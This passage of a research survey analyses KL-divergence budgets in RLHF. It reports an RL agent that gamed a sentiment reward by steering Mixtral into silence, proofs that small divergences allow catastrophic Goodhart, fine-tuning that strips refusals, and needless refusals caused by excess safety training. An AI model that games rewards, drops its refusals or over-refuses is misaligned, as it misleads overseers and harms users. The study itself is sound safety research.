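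Cohen and colleagues then prove a result about an idealized imitator $\xi$ that uses Solomonoff induction. It predicts with a weighted average of every computable predictor, and a predictor whose program is $\ell$ bits long starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so simple ones count for more. The imitator has observed trusted people up to some point. Let $E$ be a kind of event that has never happened before and now happens for the first time. Theorem 1 states that, for any reward level $v$ below the best achievable, some policy $\pi$ earns more than $v$ and stays close to the imitator for the rest of its lifetime. In bits, the proof gives

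$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \xi) < d + K(R) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes its argument, $R$ is the reward function, $h$ is the history so far and $d$ is a constant. The last term accounts for a number that the program uses to detect when it has found a good enough policy.

The proof takes any program that predicts people's behavior and adds $\Delta$ bits of code to make a second program, which makes identical predictions until $E$ happens and then predicts reward-seeking behavior. Because the second program is only $\Delta$ bits longer, its starting weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the first one's. Since $E$ has never happened, both programs have predicted all the data equally well, so their relative weights haven't changed. When $E$ happens, at least a fraction $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's prediction therefore goes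 to reward-seeking behavior. A policy can switch to that behavior using at most $\Delta$ bits of its budget, however long it then continues.

If $\Delta$ were 100 bits, the switch would use at most 69 nats. Over a million tokens, this averages less than 0.0001 nats per token. Cohen and colleagues argue that near-maximal reward could itself be dangerous, for example because a capable agent's surest way to get it might be to take control of the reward.

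More data leaves fewer events unprecedented, so the simplest remaining one becomes more complex, which could allow a larger safe budget. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, such as the logarithm of the logarithm of time. The proof uses the event "it is now time $T$", because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. Such a time could lie far beyond the agent's lifetime, so the practical meaning of the result is less clear. For their argument to apply to a real agent, a simple new event must occur while the agent is running. They point out that developers of self-driving cars keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

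Real networks may not meet the theorem's assumptions. No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, and a network of fixed size may not assign probability to every simple program. The theorem also shows only that a suitable policy exists, not that reinforcement learning would find it. The constant and the program lengths are unknown and could add up to thousands of bits, so the theorem doesn't show that a budget of 10 nats, about 14 bits, would fail. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is unrealistic, but they regard it as a model of very careful and open-minded prediction, and therefore as a warning about networks that get better at predicting.

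An experiment tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a base model. A reinforcement learning agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. A small sentiment model scored how positive each reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Mixtral was also the reference model, and the agent could diverge from it by at most 10 or 20 nats in total over a 256-token conversation. The agent's architecture enforced this limit directly, which made the test stricter than one with the usual KL penalty.

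The agents, playing the teacher, learned to send empty messages, which tended to get empty replies. The sentiment model scored these replies as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. With 20 nats, the agent also changed from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. It used most of its budget at the start. After a few silent exchanges, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost no more of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time.

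Shallow safety alignment makes this pattern possible, with a large divergence at the opening and little afterward. Cohen and colleagues also retrained the agents on conversations twice as long, with the same total budget. The agents sent empty messages about as often as in the shorter conversations when the budget was 10 nats, and more often when it was 20, although the average divergence per token had fallen. They conclude that developers should limit the total divergence rather than the average per token.

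When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it rated the unmodified base model's better than the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, the 10-nat agent was probably more than 10 nats from real teachers, even though it was within 10 nats of the imitator.

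The experiment supports the claim that an agent with a small budget can steer an imitator into simple behavior that people would not show. It does not confirm that reward-seeking policies need only a small budget because they are simple to describe, since silence is simple for other reasons. Cohen and colleagues also discarded one of the four 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward, so the remaining three may overstate how reliably training produces the exploit.

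The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns. If three equally plausible models give an action probabilities of 0%, 1% and 5%, an ordinary Bayesian imitator gives it 2% and the pessimistic one gives it 0%. The probability left over after all actions are counted is the chance that the imitator asks a person for help.

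If the set contains the true model of the people, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the people would. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the people, which restores the missing guarantee. The set contains the true model with high probability if the threshold for dropping models is low enough. The imitator also requests help less often over time. But nobody knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend a small collection of networks as a substitute where mistakes could be catastrophic. The method could also keep an agent from finding good strategies that no person would use.

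### When the reward has rare, extreme errors

Even when the reference model is fully trusted, a policy that diverges only slightly from it can have a very large proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward $U$ as the true utility $V$ plus an error $X$, and show that the outcome depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

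The proof raises the probability of a reward above $t$ to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average reward, because a reward of at least $t$ now comes with probability $c/t$. With $\bar F(t)$ for the original probability of exceeding $t$, the divergence is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\ln\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}$$

If $\bar F(t)$ falls exponentially, the logarithm grows in proportion to $t$ and the divergence stays roughly constant. If the distribution is heavy-tailed, the logarithm grows more slowly and the divergence shrinks to zero. The table gives the exact divergence for $c$ = 10.

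| Threshold $t$ | New chance of exceeding it | Divergence if $\bar F(t) = t^{-3}$ | Divergence if $\bar F(t) = e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

If the true utility is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference can't be much more useful than the reference. The reward then goes to infinity while the utility stays near its starting value, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. The name comes from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

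This is less of a concern for refusals, because a policy within 0.0003 nats of the reference can raise a harmful response rate of 1.5% only to about 1.8%. Most refusals remain, even though the optimization is useless. But if the harm from a single response can be heavy-tailed, the same proof applies to harm, and a tiny divergence can raise expected harm without limit. A quantilizer avoids this because it multiplies expected harm by at most $1/q$.

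The theorem shows that such policies exist but does not show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed KL penalty is more likely to increase both reward and divergence, and possibly utility too. They think training is likely to find such policies when developers cap the divergence or adjust the penalty to hit a target divergence. Bounding the reward rules out this problem but can create another when the true stakes are unbounded, as in stock trading.

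Measurements in "Catastrophic Goodhart" suggest that rewards from current reward models are mostly light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are very rare. The paper used two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and another called Starling 7B-alpha, to score 30,000 random token sequences. It also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked roughly normal, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The paper also describes a search for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Producing the best one 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light-tailed rewards make it likely, but don't prove, that the errors in those rewards are light-tailed too.

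Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then the best policy's utility grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. But they doubt that real errors are independent of utility. In their counterexample, utility follows a normal distribution, and the reward is exact for very good and very bad responses but noisy for mediocre ones. Extremely high rewards then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors, and selecting for them brings the average utility back to that of the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence explains why experiments find utility falling under heavy optimization even though reward models look light-tailed.

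*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) independently reached a similar conclusion about tails. It distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that utility and error are independent. If the two are jointly normal and utility varies more, selecting for a high proxy still raises utility, even when they are correlated. When they are independent and utility has twice the variance of error, the expected utility is about two thirds of the proxy threshold. This result does not apply to the example with noisy mediocre responses, because its utility and error are not jointly normal.

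When errors are heavy-tailed and depend on utility, optimizing the proxy can reduce utility. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, large errors tend to occur where utility is low, and selecting for a high proxy drives utility to its minimum. They model optimization as selecting outcomes above a proxy threshold, without a KL limit, so the example doesn't show that a small KL budget permits the same decline.

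A different divergence can also block the exploit. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order $\alpha$. At order 1 the Rényi divergence equals the KL divergence, and as the order increases it approaches the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, the quantity that a quantilizer limits. For orders above 1, the paper proves that a fixed budget keeps the gain in proxy reward finite for many heavy-tailed rewards. The theorem doesn't cover power laws such as the $t^{-3}$ example. Its bound doesn't shrink to zero with the budget, and it applies to proxy reward, so it doesn't guarantee that true utility improves.

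Zhang, Li and colleagues made a reward model's scores artificially heavy-tailed and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. Scores from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but were much steadier under higher-order penalties. They used the same multiplier for every order. Since the Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, the higher-order penalties were also stronger overall, which may explain part of the improvement.

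Correcting the reward can make a tight budget unnecessary for good performance. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tuned a reward model to avoid overrating responses. Policies trained on it without a KL penalty ended far from the reference model and still did better against human-written responses than policies trained with the penalty. But that comparison measured response quality, and a policy so far from its reference isn't guaranteed to keep refusals that the reward doesn't cover.

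## Whether the same budget is safer or riskier in a larger model

The limits that KL divergence and quantilizers place on harmful responses contain no term for the number of parameters. The safety of a KL budget might therefore not depend on model size, since the budget restricts a model's outputs rather than its training. A fixed budget of examples, steps or trained parameters could be riskier in a larger model, because a model that learns more from each example might also change more. But that efficiency could also make larger models safer, if a little good data is enough to instill or restore refusals.

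### How far the same training moves a model

The evidence that the same budget is riskier in a larger model concerns how well models learn. In the TinyLoRA experiments, larger Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters to improve at math, and Bowen and colleagues found that larger models in most series learned somewhat more harmful behavior from the same poisoned data. Neither result shows that the larger models' outputs changed more, and in two preference-learning experiments the smaller models' outputs changed more.

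*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared GPT-3 models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters trained against the same reward model. After the same number of reinforcement learning steps, the larger model had the lower KL divergence from its starting point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) compared Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters trained to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods. With the same data and penalty settings, the smallest model reached much higher divergences than the others.

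One possible reason is that a model that already does a task well has less distance to cover. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that if a model succeeds with probability $p$, the smallest divergence at which it always succeeds is

$$D_{\min} = -\ln p$$

The model reaches this minimum if it stops producing failed responses and keeps its successful ones in their original proportions. The minimum is 3.0 nats for a small model that succeeds 5% of the time and 0.9 nats for a larger one that succeeds 40% of the time, so the larger model can learn the task sooner while changing less.

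The same formula gives the amount of optimization needed to remove refusals entirely, with $p$ as the probability that the safety-trained model answers harmfully. A larger model requires more optimization only if its developer trained it to refuse more firmly.

Larger models don't always need fewer examples to learn. When Gao and colleagues trained reward models of different sizes, all of them stayed close to chance until they had about 2,000 comparisons, and the larger ones did not start improving much sooner. The researchers warn that this contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be an artifact of the setup.

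The only evidence that a fixed training budget weakens refusals more in larger models is therefore the moderate trend that Bowen and colleagues found, which reflects both how readily the models comply and how competent their answers are. Even if small and large models lose their refusals equally easily, large models can do more harm afterward because they usually contain more knowledge.

### Restoring refusals with a few examples

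Bianchi and colleagues reported in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) that a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training data, made fine-tuned LLaMA models substantially safer. Later experiments used far fewer to repair a model that had already learned to refuse. Guo and colleagues reversed the damage from 100 harmless examples with ten safety examples, and the damage from 5,000 with only 50.

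In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of safety examples to one. They fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmful examples, then trained them for ten passes on a single refusal of a question about bypassing security checks. The table gives the harmful response rates.

| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After one safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
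| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

All three models ended up refusing slightly more than they had originally. The repair also worked when the harmful data included the same question with a harmful answer.

An optimization procedure picked the repair example from 256 candidates, so "one example" understates what went into the repair. The procedure selected for bringing the model close to the original on harmful requests and close to the fine-tuned version on ordinary tasks. The choice of example affected the result. In a test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful training had raised the rate to 95.2%. Single refusals from specific categories of harm lowered it to between 0.6% and 16.4%, and three general refusals lowered it to at most 0.3%. Even the least effective example removed most of the damage.

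Model size made no visible difference to repair. Zhang, He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 100 harmful examples, then repaired each with a single example. All three recovered within ten passes. This suggests that large models are no harder to repair, but it doesn't show that they are easier. The test could not have shown that they need fewer examples, because one is already the minimum. Guo and colleagues used only models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

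A theorem in *Safety at One Shot* gives a reason to expect recovery to be equally fast at every size. The number of gradient steps needed to bring the loss within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum is at most of order

$$r \cdot \frac{\ell}{\mu} \cdot \log\frac{L_0 - L^*}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $L_0$ is the starting loss, $L^*$ is the lowest possible loss, and $\ell$ is the largest curvature of the loss. The constant $\mu$ describes how steep the loss remains as it approaches the minimum, and the effective rank $r$ is roughly the number of directions in which the loss curves strongly. The number of parameters doesn't appear, but $r$, $\ell$ and $\mu$ could all change with model size. Zhang, He and colleagues emphasize that $r$ is small for safety, but the standard bound for gradient descent under the same conditions on $\ell$ and $\mu$ depends on neither the number of parameters nor $r$. The theorem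 therefore doesn't establish that the repair is fast because the rank is low.

The main directions of the gradient from one general refusal overlapped by 0.75 to 0.94 with those from the whole set of safety examples, on a scale where 1 is complete overlap. Different refusals therefore push the weights in much the same direction, so training on one can replace training on many.

This efficiency helps whoever trains the model last. In these experiments the repair always came after the damage, but damage can also take little data. Microsoft's researchers removed the refusals of 15 models by training on a single prompt. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can add its safety examples last, but someone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune again. If larger models did learn more from each example, repairs and attacks would both be easier.

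### The cost in needless refusals

Adding too many safety examples during fine-tuning can also make a model refuse harmless requests, as *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports. Bianchi and colleagues found that excessive safety training made models refuse harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

A single safety example seems to avoid most of this downside. After Llama-3.1-8B had learned to write database queries from data that also contained 100 harmful examples, the repair only lowered its score on that task from 97.3 to 97.1. Using more safety examples made Zhang, He and colleagues' models noticeably worse at the task and little safer. But database queries, math problems and conversation summaries rarely look dangerous, so good scores on them don't rule out needless refusals of other requests.

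The margin between too weak and too strong a safety update can be narrow. In another experiment, Zhang, He and colleagues skipped training and added the main directions of the safety gradient to the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat at different strengths. Harmful responses dropped sharply once the strength passed 0.8. Above 1.2, the model began rejecting many harmless requests.

Guo and colleagues measured general ability after repairing Llama models that they had fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. Most scores rose or barely changed, but one model lost 10.6 points on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about short passages. None of these experiments compares needless refusals across model sizes, so it is unknown whether a larger model can relearn refusals with fewer side effects.

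### The divergence at which true reward peaks

If the effect of a KL budget doesn't depend on model size, the same divergence should help or harm small and large models equally. Gao and colleagues tested this for reward optimization. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment and trained smaller proxy reward models on its preference labels. They then optimized language models against the proxies and tracked the large reward model's score as the true reward.

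With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

In best-of-$n$ sampling, the gain at first grows almost in proportion to $d$, so four times the divergence gives about twice the gain. The true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. Beyond that point, the second term grows faster than the first, and the true reward falls even as the proxy reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ curve to samples of up to 1,000 responses (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 (about 10 nats).

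Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and allowed more optimization before the true reward fell. The size of the model being optimized mattered much less. The divergence at which the true reward peaked and the gap between proxy and true reward were both almost the same for the models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less because it started better. This is the best direct evidence that a KL budget doesn't need to change with model size, but it covers only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues note that a more careful study might find a trend.

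The study by Gao and colleagues measures response quality, not refusals. They warn that a very small but well-targeted change could substantially alter a model's behavior within a small KL budget, and removing refusals fits that description well. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling for a similar gain, so a budget that suits one method may not suit another.

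Rafailov and colleagues found an effect of model size when they varied the penalty on divergence and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model showed signs of over-optimization almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to it. With IPO, a method related to DPO, the largest model showed little or no over-optimization.

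The two results may differ because DPO and related methods have no separate reward model. The trained model itself encodes the reward, so using a larger model also means using a larger reward model, which Gao and colleagues found to be more robust. Rafailov and colleagues also found that the smallest model relied more on response length, a simple feature that a weak reward model can overvalue.

The Pythia results also show how a KL penalty differs from a KL limit. A penalty applies a fixed rate to each nat of divergence but doesn't cap the total, and at the same rate the smallest model diverged much more. Developers who reuse a penalty setting on a model of another size may therefore get a different amount of divergence, even if they intended the same limit.

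### How a KL budget should grow with preference data

Aouad and colleagues connect the KL budget to the amount of data behind the reward. In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. With a budget of $K$ nats and $M$ comparisons, the gain in average true reward is at most

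$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Each term in the minimum reflects a different bottleneck. A budget of $K$ nats is enough to pick the best of about $e^K$ random responses. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the average, so the gain is about $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. But $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. A policy can do no better than chance among responses it has no information about, so more divergence stops helping once $K$ exceeds about $\ln(2pM)$.

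Aouad and colleagues conclude that the budget should grow with $\ln(pM)$. Ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more nats, and twice as many about 0.7. They also construct policies that come within a constant factor of the bound, so its square-root form is tight up to that factor.

Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true rewards. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, then used the proxies to choose among 8,192 responses to each test prompt. For the smallest proxy, curves based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ and $\ln M$ fit almost equally well, explaining 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation in the best gain. The square-root form fit significantly better for the two larger proxies when the comparisons contained no noise.

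The larger datasets also had more varied prompts. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement attributed to more comparisons may come from this variety.

Aouad and colleagues varied the size of the reward model but not the size of the policy. All the responses came from one model with 4 billion parameters, and the researchers selected or reweighted those responses without training the model. The formula has no term for policy size, but the experiments don't test whether it needs one.

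A budget chosen this way may be too large to protect refusals. With 10,000 comparisons and $p$ = 0.01, the rule suggests about 4.6 nats. The harmful fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat required at least 3.3 nats on the harmful requests, so a 4.6-nat limit would not rule it out. The rule's constants are rough, and it estimates how much divergence is useful given the reward data, not how much would preserve refusals. It also doesn't ensure that the reference model is a safe stand-in for trusted people, which is the problem Cohen and colleagues identified.

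### Whether divergence predicts the loss of refusals

A KL limit would be more useful for safety if divergence on an ordinary task predicted what happens to refusals. Shenfeld and colleagues found that such divergence predicts changes in general skills. They use the name "RL's Razor" for reinforcement learning's tendency to find solutions close to the starting model.

Two further tests by Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the link is more than a coincidence, and that what the model learned to output mattered more than the training algorithm. In their image-classification experiment, many labelings counted as correct, so they could calculate the correct one closest to the original model. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the other test, supervised training on the outputs of a model already trained by reinforcement learning preserved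 earlier skills as well as reinforcement learning did.

Larger models were no better at avoiding the trade-off between learning new skills and keeping old ones. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on science questions. The larger models started with better general skills, but all three reached high accuracy only by losing a substantial part of those skills. This fits the view that size matters little, although the comparison plots old skills against new ones and doesn't test whether a nat of divergence causes equal forgetting at each size.

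None of the six language benchmarks in the study measures refusals. *Retaining by Doing* included two safety datasets among its tests for forgetting. Supervised training of Llama-3.1-8B on general knowledge questions lowered its average score on the other tasks by 38.5 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by 0.2. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most cases, so the penalty was not the main reason the model forgot less. But these averages combine safety with math and other skills, so a small loss of refusals could go unnoticed.

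There is some indirect evidence that the pattern extends to refusals. Fraser and colleagues found that training on a model's own answers damages refusals less. RL's Razor would predict this, because those answers should require less divergence.

Divergence on the new task doesn't directly measure how a model's answers to harmful requests have changed, because the task usually contains no such requests. A model could change little on math problems but a lot in how it opens its answers to harmful requests. When the reward or the training data favors harmful answers, even the solution closest to the original model no longer refuses. A direct test would measure divergence on the training task and refusals on harmful requests in the same models, across several datasets, seeds and model sizes. Until someone runs this test, low divergence on ordinary prompts is a reason for optimism about general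 skills but only weak evidence that refusals have survived.

### Budgets compared across model sizes

The table compares what each kind of budget holds constant when someone applies it to a larger model.

| Budget | What stays fixed | What can change with size | How direct the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | The training data | How much the model learns from the data, and how capable its harmful answers are | Direct but mixed for harmful data, up to 72 billion parameters. One safety example restored refusals at three sizes. |
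| Gradient steps | The number of updates | How far the outputs move | Two sizes in one reinforcement learning setup, where the larger model moved less. No comparison of refusals. |
| Trained parameters | The number of values that training can adjust | How much of the possible improvement they can produce | Direct for math, where larger Qwen models generally needed fewer. Indirect for refusals. |
| KL penalty | The price of each nat | The total divergence | Direct for summaries at three sizes, where the smallest model moved furthest. |
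| KL limit | The highest possible harmful response rate, if the starting rate and the prompts are the same | The starting rate, and the harm that one response can do | Proved for the ceiling. Gao and colleagues compared the peak of true reward at two sizes, but not refusals. |
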